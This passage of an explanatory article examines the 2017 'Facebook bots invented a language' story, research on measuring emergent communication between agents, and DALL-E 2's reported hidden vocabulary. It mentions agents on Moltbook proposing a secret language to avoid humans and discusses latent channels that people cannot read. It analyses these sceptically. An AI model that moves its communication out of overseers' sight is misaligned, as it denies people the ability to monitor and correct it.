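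The most lasting addition to the story was the claim that the bots' language was efficient. Wilson wrote that the software had learned to get the best deal with "more speed and efficiency", and later articles described the language as an efficient shorthand. The transcript doesn't look like efficient shorthand. Alice's first message is about 20 words long, and the published exchange runs to 12 messages without reaching a deal. People playing the same game wrote much shorter messages and needed only about half as many. Bob's first line, as Snopes and Sneha quote it from Wilson, also lacks the long row of full stops after the words, which makes the message look shorter than it was.

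Wilson's article also made the end of the experiment part of the story. Slashdot's summary of July 16, 2017, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, quotes the line "Then they stopped it." Lewis had given Wilson an ordinary reason: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". But Wilson also asked whether people should let AI systems "gossip out of our earshot". He meant that people might be unable to follow such conversations, which is a reasonable concern about future systems but doesn't imply that these two bots were hiding anything. Some readers joked about the darker possibility. The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can't Understand*, based on Wilson's article, declared that Facebook had luckily "shut the robot revolution down before it could begin".

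### The shutdown headlines

The day after Wilson's article appeared, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. On July 24, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called such warnings "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The BBC later suggested that this quarrel may have renewed interest in the chatbot story, in an article that the Ghanaian station Citi 97.3 FM republished as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017).

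Sneha traced how the new version reached the Indian press. On July 29, the website Inquisitr combined the transcript from Wilson's article with a comparison to Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr's story on July 30, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. IANS also wrongly placed the incident a few days after the argument between Musk and Zuckerberg, although Facebook had published the research in June.

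By July 31, news outlets were reporting the story as an emergency. McKay (2017), in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, quotes the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". International Business Times asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's somewhat exasperated article *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* One British tabloid quoted a robotics professor as saying that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

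The Independent made the claim that week in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) and later partly withdrew it. On July 31, Kirkpatrick (2017) copied the story's opening to the website Robohub under the same title, beginning "Facebook has shut down two artificial intelligences". The Independent's current text begins "Facebook abandoned an experiment" and ends with a note explaining that fear of the results was not the reason, though the headline still includes "shut down".

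The article also retains its own argument that the bots had a language, suggesting that their speech has rules because they "keep stressing their own name". The bots never wrote either name. "Bob" and "Alice" are labels in front of their messages.

The researchers had said nothing about panic or an emergency, and Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He confirmed that the team had stopped some experiments because the bots "weren't using English words as people do", and had then used additional techniques to correct this. The team made the change before the paper came out in June, about six weeks before the headlines.

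Wilson thought that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots. When Sneha asked him about the shutdown, he wondered whether reprogramming a bot means shutting it down for a moment and said, "I mean, probably?" The word "shutdown" was defensible in that sense, but it was misleading because it suggested that someone had shut the bots down out of fear.

The claim that the bots were hiding their meaning has even less support. They earned points for the items they obtained, not for confusing human readers. They also had no information about whether anyone was reading, so they could not have changed their wording to avoid being understood.

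### What the researchers said about code words

Batra replied to the coverage in a Facebook post, which Netimperative and Sneha date to July 31. He called the reports "clickbaity and irresponsible" but did not link to any because he feared this would lead to more quotes being taken out of context. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) prints much of the post. Batra explained that agents trying to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward", and that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. If it were, he wrote, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine".

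He did not deny that the bots had invented a language, but said that agents inventing languages was an established field of research, with publications going back decades. Lewis also told Snopes that "in some sense, they had a simple language that they could use to communicate," though people found it hard to understand. Both researchers rejected the alarm but accepted a modest version of the language claim. They were better placed than anyone else to judge, because they had seen many more of these conversations than the one in the press. But neither published an analysis that would let others check whether the bots understood each other.

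Batra made his best-known remark in his interview with Wilson: "Agents will drift off understandable language and invent codewords for themselves." He gave the example of someone repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. He began the example with "Like if I say", so he was illustrating how a code could work, not decoding the transcript, which doesn't contain the word "the".

His example is also hard to apply to the transcript. Alice repeats "to me" at least eight times in her first message, but no pool in the game held more than seven items, so the repetitions can't simply be a count of the items she requested. They could still have meant something else. Batra also told Wilson, in a passage quoted by The Mary Sue, that a special token could stand for "a very complicated thought". That claim is about what such systems can do, and readers can't tell from the messages whether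 these two bots did it.

Later accounts often lost the distinction. In 2026, Kahn translated one of Bob's lines, "i i can i i i everything else", as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". He didn't attribute this translation to Batra, whom he interviewed for the article. To get "three" from Bob's line, the reader has to count the three i's after "can" and ignore the two before it.

### The corrections

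The corrections began on the same day as Batra's post. They dealt well with the supposed panic but were less careful about the language. Gizmodo and the BBC both reassured readers with a claim that nobody had tested. McKay wrote in Gizmodo that the bots had only begun "chatting back and forth in a derived shorthand". The BBC quoted him and added that the networks had modified human language "for the purposes of more efficient interaction".

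Some corrections introduced new mistakes. According to the BBC article that Citi 97.3 FM carried, Facebook had programmed the bots to experiment with language to see how that affected their dominance in the discussion. The paper describes no such aim. The Register reported that somebody had found and fixed a "software bug", which isn't in the paper either. An unhelpful reward is a flaw in an experiment's design, and it can cause problems even when the software runs exactly as written.

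The Register was the most sceptical that the bots had a language. Its reporter thought they were "hardly speaking in a language, let alone developing one". Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student and an intern at OpenAI, told the site that agents often develop simple signals when they work together, but that the results are "never language-like" because the tasks are so limited. Lowe's view is compatible with Lewis's, since Lewis claimed only a simple language "in some sense". They disagree mainly about how much structure a system of signals needs to count as a language.

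Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that large corporate laboratories were partly responsible for the hype. He said they promoted their results in material that looked like journalism but made little effort to be objective. He was speaking about the industry in general, but the Facebook case fits his complaint quite well, since the phrase that started the coverage was in the company's announcement and not in the paper.

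### The return of the story in 2021

Four years later the shutdown story was circulating again on social media, and USA Today and the fact-checking site Misbar both published fact-checks. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) describes posts claiming that Facebook had to shut down "two AI robots" because they were communicating in their own language. Many of the posts included pictures of frightening machines.

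Such pictures had accompanied the story from early on. In 2017, the Sun illustrated it with scary-looking androids, according to the BBC article on Citi 97.3 FM's website. The real bots had no bodies and were part of a research experiment. Facebook had never released them to its users.

### Three comparisons: interlingua, GibberLink and Moltbook

The coverage in 2017 often mentioned a supposed precedent at Google. The Independent reported that the AI behind Google Translate had "created its own language", which it translated things into and then out of. In the underlying research, from November 2016, Google's engineers trained a single network to translate between several languages, and it could then translate directly between some pairs for which it had seen no examples, such as Japanese and Korean. They found that the network tended to represent sentences with the same meaning by similar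 numbers, whatever language the sentences were in. The engineers took this as a sign of an "interlingua", a common representation of meaning. In a passage that the BBC quoted, Google wrote that the network "must be encoding something about the semantics of the sentence".

Training produced that representation without anyone designing it. But it is an internal state of one network, much like the embeddings described earlier, and not a set of messages between two agents. Calling the interlingua a language is a metaphor, and calling it secret would make little sense, since the engineers found it by examining the network.

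The GibberLink demonstration of February 2025 used a real code, but people had made it. A video showed two AI voice assistants discussing a hotel booking by phone. After each identified the other as an AI, they switched from spoken English to rapid beeps. Two software developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had built the demonstration at a hackathon and set up the assistants to make the switch. The beeps came from ggwave, an open-source program by Georgi Gerganov that sends data as sound, much as old modems did. The assistants were sending ordinary text, which anyone with the same program could decode.

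On Moltbook, by contrast, there was a proposal but no evidence of a working code. Kahn quotes a technology site's report that one AI was calling on others "to invent a secret language to avoid humans". The Moltbook agents' weights no longer changed, so reward could not push their wording away from English over thousands of conversations, as it had with the Facebook bots in 2017. But a post about private channels became part of the text from which other agents produced their replies, so a single post could lead to many more on the same theme.

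It is also unclear how many of the posts were the agents' own idea, because users can tell their agents what to write about. Batra made this point to Kahn and added that the models' training data no doubt included coverage of his own experiment. A bot that proposes a secret language may therefore be repeating newspaper stories from 2017 about Facebook's bots.

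## How to test whether two agents share a code

Batra had seen agents invent code words in his own research. He co-wrote *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), which describes two agents that started without any English and developed codes that let them solve their task every time in training. The codes resembled a language only after the researchers cut the agents' vocabulary and removed one agent's memory.

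Each of the 64 objects in the game has one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent, the answerer, sees an object, for example a red filled square. The other agent, the questioner, can't see it but has a task, for example to name its shape and colour. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one. The symbols have no meaning at the start. The questioner then names the two attributes. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise, and REINFORCE adjusts their weights, as it did for the Facebook bots.

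Success in this game is good evidence of communication, because only the answerer is shown the object and only the questioner is given the task. A questioner that guessed at random would get both attributes right once in 16 attempts on average. To find out what kind of code the agents had developed, Kottur and colleagues trained them on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, training objects | Both right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
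|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

With 64 symbols each, the agents built a lookup table. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to identify the whole object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a red filled triangle. The table had no entries for objects the agents had never discussed, so the code usually failed on them.

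The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The questioner named both attributes with its first symbol, such as X for style and shape, and its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answerer used its two replies together to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so the second reply meant nothing without the first.

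Stable meanings appeared when the answerer had only four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell the first question from the second, so a symbol had to work the same way in both. The questioner came to use Y to ask about shape, X about colour and Z about style. For a red filled square, the answerer replied 2 ("square") to Y and 4 ("red") to X. The symbol 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. In most of the remaining errors, the questioner asked the right question but the answerer gave the wrong answer.

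The test was small, with about 13 objects (a fifth of the total) and six possible tasks for each, so the percentages correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78. The difference between 20 and 58 is still large enough to support the main conclusion that agents can communicate well in a code with no reusable parts.

The lookup table also shows why a transcript can mislead. Those agents appear to take turns asking and answering, but the answers hardly depended on the questions. Even a deal in Facebook's game is weak evidence of a shared code, because two bots can reach one through fixed habits. A test therefore has to measure how each message affects the agent that receives it.

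### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) provides the terms for such a test. Ryan Lowe, the lead author, had commented on the Facebook bots in The Register, and his co-author Yann Dauphin had worked on the bots.

An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour. A driver who indicates before every turn on an empty road shows only positive signalling, because no one is there to react. Lowe and colleagues found that most of the measures then in use detected only positive signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, measures how much an agent's message reveals about that agent's next action, so it can be high even if no other agent reacts.

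To measure listening, they propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). The experimenter gives the receiver each possible message in turn, keeps everything else in the game the same, and records how likely the receiver is to take each action. For one game, the result is

CIC = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) · p(a | m) · log₂ [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

where p(m) is the probability that the sender chooses message m, p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after that message, and p(a) is the probability of the action averaged over the messages. With a logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit.

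Suppose the sender chooses "ba" or "du" with equal probability. The receiver goes left with a probability of 0.9 after "ba" and 0.1 after "du", so it goes left half the time overall. The message "ba" contributes two terms:

- followed by left: 0.5 × 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.38
- followed by right: 0.5 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.12

The sum is about 0.27. By symmetry, "du" contributes the same amount, so the CIC is 0.53 bits. If the receiver always went left after "ba" and right after "du", the CIC would be 1 bit. If it went left with probability 0.9 after either message, p(a | m) would equal p(a), so every logarithm and the CIC would be zero, even if "ba" and "du" perfectly revealed what the sender had seen.

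Lowe and colleagues calculate this for each game separately and then take the average, because pooling the games first can hide the messages' effect on the receiver. Suppose "ba" means the sender will go left and "du" means it will go right. In half of the games the receiver does best to go the same way, and in the other half the opposite way. A receiver that always responds correctly goes left half the time after either message, so in the pooled data the messages seem to have no effect.

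### Agents that signalled without being heard

In the main experiment, two agents see a table of payoffs, send each other one symbol and then choose their actions at the same time. The payoffs are random and change every game, and the agents' interests partly overlap.

The agents seemed to communicate. In games with four actions and six symbols, speaker consistency was 0.51, compared with about 0.01 for agents that sent random symbols. When Lowe and colleagues plotted one pair's behaviour, they saw that one agent clearly signalled its next action.

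But the receivers hardly reacted to the messages. CIC was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89 per cent of the games with two actions, 98 per cent of those with four and 99.9 per cent of those with eight. The formula implies a minimum of zero, but the published minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols (1.386 for four symbols), so the figures seem to include a constant. The relevant measure is the distance from the minimum, which averaged only 0.022 in the games with two actions.

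Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents on a scrambled channel, which replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so the messages could not help the agents. In the games with four actions, speaker consistency was still 0.49, and the agents earned 1.60 on average, compared with 1.63 when the channel worked.

This happened because a single network produced both the action and the message, splitting into two outputs only at the last step. Its inner layers learned to sort games by the action they called for. The message output drew on the same layers, so different actions tended to come with different messages. Speaker consistency was 0.43 even when the researchers left the message output at its random starting weights. Using separate networks for actions and messages lowered it to 0.12, and to 0.03 or less in the other two sizes of game.

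The receivers also had little to gain from using the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the partner's action, and it did about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message together.

The Facebook bots also used the same weights to choose a proposal and to word it. The number of times Alice wrote "to me" could therefore have depended on what she was bargaining for as a by-product of her network, even if Bob made no use of it.

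### Repeated symbols in a similar negotiation

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a game based on Facebook's. Two agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knows how much the other values each item. They exchange strings of arbitrary symbols instead of English. In one version, neither agent sees the other's proposals, so the strings are their only means of communication.

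When each agent earned only the value of its own share, most messages were one fixed symbol repeated, whatever was in the pool. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from the messages and the pool. It was right 21 per cent of the time for one agent and 25 per cent for the other, compared with 20 per cent for a classifier given blank inputs. The messages didn't improve the outcome either, as the two agents together obtained 75 per cent of the best possible joint score with messages and 77 per cent without communication.

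The result changed when each agent earned the sum of both agents' scores. They reached 99 per cent of the best joint score with messages and 95 per cent without. The classifier identified the second agent's values 81 per cent of the time and the first agent's 26 per cent, as the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. In one game the first agent sent "3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3" in both of its turns, while the second sent "6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4".

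Cao and colleagues also show that predicting an outcome accurately from agents' messages doesn't prove the messages contain a code. Given the selfish agents' messages and the pool, the classifier predicted the accepted proposal with 94 per cent accuracy. It was just as accurate with the messages blanked out, because the agents proposed to take everything each time.

The Facebook bots were selfish in the same sense, so this experiment gives some support to the view that their repetitions carried no information. The support is indirect because Cao's agents had to build a code from nothing, while Facebook's started with a working language and could have kept part of it.

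### A test for the Facebook bots

A researcher with two bots that produce text like Alice's and Bob's can stop a negotiation after one of Alice's messages, change the message, and let Bob's network continue with the same items, values and earlier conversation. At the end, the network gives a probability for each possible division of the items. Comparing these probabilities for the original and changed messages shows whether the change affected how Bob's network would divide the items.

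The table shows what to expect if the repetitions are noise, if their number marks a quantity (as in Batra's example of saying "the" five times), or if Alice's string is an adversarial input that pushes Bob's network towards a generous division.

| Change | Noise | Repetition marks a quantity | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Alice other items or values | No useful pattern in the repetitions | The number changes with the quantity | Alice may send the same string |
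| Add or remove one "to me" | Bob's division stays the same | Bob's division shifts by a matching amount | Bob's division stays the same or jumps irregularly |
| Use Alice's message from another game | Bob's division stays the same | Bob's division fits the quantity in the other game | Bob still gives in if the message contains the string |
| Replace the repetitions with ordinary English | Bob's division stays the same | Bob loses the information about the quantity | Bob stops giving in |

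Adding or removing repetitions would help separate the three best explanations. If each extra "to me" consistently added one item, that would be strong evidence of a quantity code. An irregular jump would suggest that the string exploits a weakness in Bob's network. The researcher would have to repeat the test over many games, because a quantity code should work for different pools of items and different values.

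The test would also need many versions of the message. Cope and Schoots (2021) define a degree of listening in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, in which an agent listens to a message with sensitivity s if it would have responded differently to at least s other messages. Under a quantity code, Bob should respond differently to two, three, four and five repetitions, so each message would have a high sensitivity. If only one string has a special effect, Bob will respond the same way to all the others, and each of those will have a sensitivity of 1.

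Deleting Alice's message would be a poor test. Lowe and colleagues warn that networks can fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, so Bob might respond oddly to a missing message even if he had never used anything Alice wrote. Messages from other games avoid most of this problem because they come from the same sender and look similar.

Pairing Alice with a new partner would provide further evidence, but if her message failed, it could still belong to a real code between her and Bob. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also describes the foraging agents mentioned earlier. Pairs that had trained together succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, yet each agent failed when paired with a copy of itself, apparently because it had learned to understand its partner's signals but not its own.

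Success with a new partner would be more informative. If a bot trained only on human conversations also conceded in response to the repetitions, a convention between Alice and Bob could not explain it, and an adversarial effect would be more likely. The researcher would have to keep the words "balls have zero" constant and vary only what follows, because the bot might respond to those words as ordinary English.

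### What the published exchange contains

The published lines don't include the items in the pool, either bot's private values, or the final division. Without this information, nobody can check whether a number in the text matches anything in the game.

The repetitions vary little. In Language Log's reprint of the exchange, Alice writes "to me" seven times after "balls have a ball". After "balls have zero" or "balls have 0", she writes it eight times and adds a stray "to". The number of repetitions is therefore predictable from the words before them. The messages with "zero" or "0" end after 20 words, in the middle of a phrase, which looks more like a length limit than a choice.

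Bob's "i" is a better candidate for a quantity, because his messages contain it one, three or five times. But Alice's replies don't vary with that number in any obvious way. Two of Bob's messages contain five, and Alice answers one with "a ball" and the other with "0". A few messages from one game can't rule out a code, since her replies could also depend on what came earlier.

Nobody appears to have published such a test on the 2017 bots. The evidence that the messages worked is still the spokesperson's remark that such conversations sometimes ended in a deal. Facebook released its code in 2017, so someone could train new bots without the two safeguards and test those. But the new bots' language might drift differently, so the experiment would show what this kind of training tends to produce rather than what Alice and Bob were doing.

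### Tests on language-model agents

Among recent similar tests on language models, the closest parallel to Alice's repetitions is *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of agents running on GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3 played four simple games in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Before choosing, each agent sent a list of ten numbers with no explanation, and nobody had told the agents what the numbers should mean.

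Many lists were repetitive. In a game about clearing a snowdrift, the most common exchange with GPT-4o was a row of 3s from the agent with a cooperative personality and a row of 5s from the selfish one. Three was each player's reward if both cooperated, and five was the reward for leaving the work to the other, but the sender's move couldn't be predicted from these numbers. In 18 runs of a stag-hunting game, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s and its partner answered with 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those runs.

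Buscemi and colleagues tested whether messages influenced the agents that received them by measuring how closely an agent's choice was associated with the most frequent number in the message it had received. They compared this with the association after shuffling the messages between runs. In games with a single round, the association was significant in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game, personalities and number format, where chance would produce about three. When a computer program supplied random numbers in place of the agents' messages, the association was significant in none of 53 combinations.

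In another condition, the researchers told the agents only to output random numbers. The numbers still appeared to have an effect, and the association was significant in 23 of 57 combinations. Models are poor at producing random numbers, and a partner can respond to the patterns that remain, even when the sender has no instruction to communicate.

This evidence has a weakness because the researchers didn't swap messages while keeping the rest of the game the same. The second agent wrote its list after seeing the first agent's, and both agents saw both lists before they chose. If the first agent's numbers influenced both its own choice and the second agent's numbers, the first agent would seem to use the reply even if it ignored it. Random numbers from a program can't produce that false association. Swapping messages would avoid the problem, which affects only half of the data because the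 second agent's list could not influence the one it had received.

A message may affect what the recipient does without helping with the task. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements for agents that hold different pieces of evidence. The message format has to preserve the information the task needs, the sender has to select and send the relevant part, and the recipient has to use it correctly. Because the ideal answer to each task is known exactly, the study can distinguish the limits of a way of communicating from mistakes in using it.

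Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, swapped messages between problems to test agents that pass each other the numbers inside their networks instead of text, so people can't read the messages. A sender works on a mathematics problem and passes its internal state to a receiver, which gives the answer. Zhang and Emu compared the receiver's accuracy with the right message, with no message, and with a message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different problem.

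On competition problems, the message raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, by 15 percentage points. A message about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only the other 6.7 came from the content. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 10 points with the right message and 8.1 with the wrong one. The 1.9-point difference could easily be chance, since the test used only 40 problems. Much of the benefit thus came from receiving a message of the usual kind, whatever problem it was about. Zhang and Emu note that communication can help in other ways, such as by adding computation.

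A receiver can also use the information in a message even if the message doesn't improve its overall score. On easier word problems, the correct message lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1 point compared with no message, while a message about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points. The 5.2-point difference shows that the model was using the message's content.

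## How nonsense words were found in DALL-E 2's pictures

Researchers can swap messages between problems when one agent writes and another responds, but DALL-E 2 had no second agent. The program drew the strings, and two people copied them out and gave them back to it as prompts. Different parts of DALL-E 2 draw lettering and process prompts, so judging the result requires some knowledge of how the program turns a prompt into a picture.

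### From a prompt to a picture

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe DALL-E 2 as a chain of networks. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. CLIP also has an image encoder, which turns pictures into embeddings. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on captioned pictures from a pool of about 650 million, moving each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. As a result, the words "a robin on a branch" and a photograph of a robin on a branch get similar embeddings.

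The two lists are not identical, so a network called the prior predicts what the image embedding of a suitable picture would be. It uses diffusion, a technique in which a network learns to remove random noise. During training, the procedure adds noise to the embedding of a real picture and minimises

E[ ‖f(zₜ, t, y) − z‖² ]

Here z is the picture's true embedding, zₜ is the same embedding with noise at level t, y is the caption, and f(zₜ, t, y) is the network's estimate of z. For a new prompt, the prior starts from pure noise and removes it in 64 steps. It does this twice and keeps the result that fits the text embedding better.

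The decoder then draws the picture, also by diffusion. It starts from a grid of 64 by 64 random pixels and removes the noise in 250 steps, guided by the image embedding and by the caption, which reaches it through another text encoder. Two more networks enlarge the picture to 256 and then 1,024 pixels on each side. Ramesh and colleagues summarise the two main steps as

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

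The probability of a picture x given a caption y is the probability of the picture's embedding z given y, times the probability of x given both z and y.

Both steps start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, but the pictures have a lot in common. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, got ten pictures per caption, the default number. All ten pictures for a caption were in the same artistic style, even though the captions rarely asked for one. Ten pictures from a nonsense prompt may therefore resemble each other even if the prompt has no meaning.

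### Why the lettering was garbled

When Ramesh and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for "A sign that says deep learning", it produced signs with text like "Deinp Lerpt" and "Diep Deep", as transcribed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary*. Nonsense text also appeared without being requested. Marcus and colleagues asked for a baseball game between Supreme Court justices and the FBI, and the captions in the pictures were all gibberish.

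Ramesh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the image embedding may not record the spelling of written words precisely, though it does register writing in some form. In one test, the word "iPod" was placed over a picture of a Granny Smith apple, and because of the text CLIP gave a 99.98 per cent probability that the picture showed an iPod. An embedding could therefore indicate that a picture contains writing about vegetables without specifying the letters.

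The other cause is byte-pair encoding, which hides the caption's spelling from DALL-E 2. If "learning" is a single token, the model receives one number for the whole word and no information about its eight letters. To draw the word correctly, it would need to have been trained on pictures that show the word written out. The networks that enlarge the picture cannot correct the spelling later because they do not receive the caption.

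Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, tested the second explanation on text encoders from Google. For each encoder, they trained another network to spell a word from the encoder's output for that word. The network correctly spelled 66 per cent of the most common English words with the largest version of T5, which reads multi-letter tokens, and 98 per cent with ByT5, which reads text byte by byte (in English, letter by letter). Common words were no easier than rare ones for T5, because 87 per cent of the common words reached it as single tokens, with no separate parts.

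Liu and colleagues then trained image generators that differed mainly in their text encoders, and those with access to individual letters were better at drawing words. On rare words, their best models beat existing generators by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers list DALL-E 2 among the systems without such access, but they didn't retrain it with a different encoder. Their experiments show that lacking access to letters is enough to cause garbled lettering, but they don't measure how much it contributed to DALL-E 2's.

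Image generators have since become much better at lettering. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text among the newer model's improvements. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 can draw legible text ten pixels high in twelve languages, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text*. Training data is part of the reason. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), for example, describes adding a larger share of text-heavy pictures late in training to improve the lettering.

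The remaining failures are on much harder requests. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) asked for images such as a page with twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 41.5 per cent of the text tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 in 30.4 per cent. The OpenAI figure rose to 62.2 per cent when a language model rewrote the prompts first, so many of the failures probably came from working out what to write rather than from drawing the letters. Daras and Dimakis's method starts from garbled text, so it cannot be used when a generator spells "vegetables" correctly.

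### From the picture back to a prompt

Daras and Dimakis, both at the University of Texas at Austin, could enter prompts and see the resulting pictures but had no access to DALL-E 2's embeddings or weights. To find the program's word for vegetables, they suggest asking for a picture that should contain it, such as a book with the word on it, a subtitled conversation about vegetables, or the word written in ten languages.

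The next step is to copy some of the text in the picture and enter it as a new prompt. If the new pictures share a subject, that subject is the text's supposed meaning.

Many of the characters in the pictures were distorted, and Daras and Dimakis deciphered them by hand, according to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Their spellings vary. The paper gives the text from a picture of whales as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" and says this is at least close to what the picture shows, while their web page gives "Wa ch zod rea". The web page also describes entering "Apoploe vesrreaitars", with an r near the end, and getting birds. If that isn't a typing error, the prompt still produced birds with one letter changed, which would be useful evidence of robustness. But neither the paper nor the web page compares the two spellings.

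The paper shows results for four strings and one combination of them.

| Prompt | Caption of the picture it came from | What DALL-E 2 drew | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles | Vegetables | Not stated |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | The same | Birds, and sometimes flying insects when the prompt named a style | No figure, but "much more robust" than the bug phrase |
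| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | The same, in a repeat of the experiment | Bugs or pests, otherwise mostly other animals | About half of the pictures |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Two whales talking about food, with subtitles | Seafood | Not stated |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | None (a combination of two strings) | Birds eating bugs | Some of the pictures |

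Daras and Dimakis conclude from these results that some nonsense prompts give consistent pictures, that the text in a picture sometimes matches the caption that produced it, and that the words can be combined. The evidence for each conclusion is different, and one could be right while the others are wrong.

### Do nonsense prompts give consistent pictures?

The claim that the words give consistent pictures has the best support. The paper includes pictures of birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" on its own and of flying creatures in several styles. Some of the other text that the researchers copied out gave unrelated pictures, so consistency was not automatic. These failures are an informal comparison, but the researchers don't report how many there were.

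The paper also doesn't state how many pictures the researchers generated for any prompt. The only frequency it gives is "about half", for how often the bug phrase produced bugs. If that estimate came from a single set of ten pictures, five with bugs would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 81 per cent for the true rate. The Decoder nevertheless reported that the researchers had demonstrated a hidden vocabulary in "numerous experiments".

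A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with other nonsense. Suppose somebody made up 100 strings of similar length and letter mix, and 30 of them produced mostly pictures of birds. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would then be an ordinary example of how DALL-E 2 responded to Latin-looking text, and its origin in a picture of farmers would be irrelevant. If only one of the 100 produced mostly birds, the phrase from the farmers picture would be unusual. The results for the bug phrase make this comparison especially important, because the half of the pictures that didn't show bugs mostly showed other animals. DALL-E 2 may have tended to draw animals for text of this kind, with bugs as one common result.

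The researchers chose their examples after much trial and error, but this does not by itself undermine the claim that some nonsense prompts are consistent. If a string gives birds in 90 of 100 new pictures, that result holds no matter how many other strings failed before it. The pictures have to be new because counting the ones that led the researchers to choose the string would make it look more consistent than it is.

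### Does the drawn text match its caption?

If a nonsense prompt produces pictures of birds, that shows only how DALL-E 2 responds to an input. To call the string part of a vocabulary, we would also need evidence that DALL-E 2 draws it when given a caption about birds. Daras and Dimakis claim this cautiously, saying that the text it draws "sometimes" translates into something that matches the caption.

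"Vicootes" is a direct match, since the caption mentions vegetables and the new prompt produced pictures of them. The seafood is a reasonable match for whales talking about food. In the introduction, the researchers also say that they asked for an image of the word "airplane" and that entering the resulting gibberish as a prompt often produced airplanes. That would be a useful third case, but the paper includes neither the gibberish nor the pictures.

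The birds and bugs fit less well because the caption about the farmers mentions neither. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers may be discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. But farmers might just as well discuss rain, tractors or cows, and nobody had decided beforehand which subjects would count as a failure, so almost any rural subject could have counted as a match.

Trial and error matters much more for this claim than for the claim of consistency. Suppose a string has a 5 per cent chance of giving pictures that happen to suit its caption. Someone who tries 40 strings will find two such cases on average, and has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of finding at least one. Without knowing the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the published matches exceed what chance would produce.

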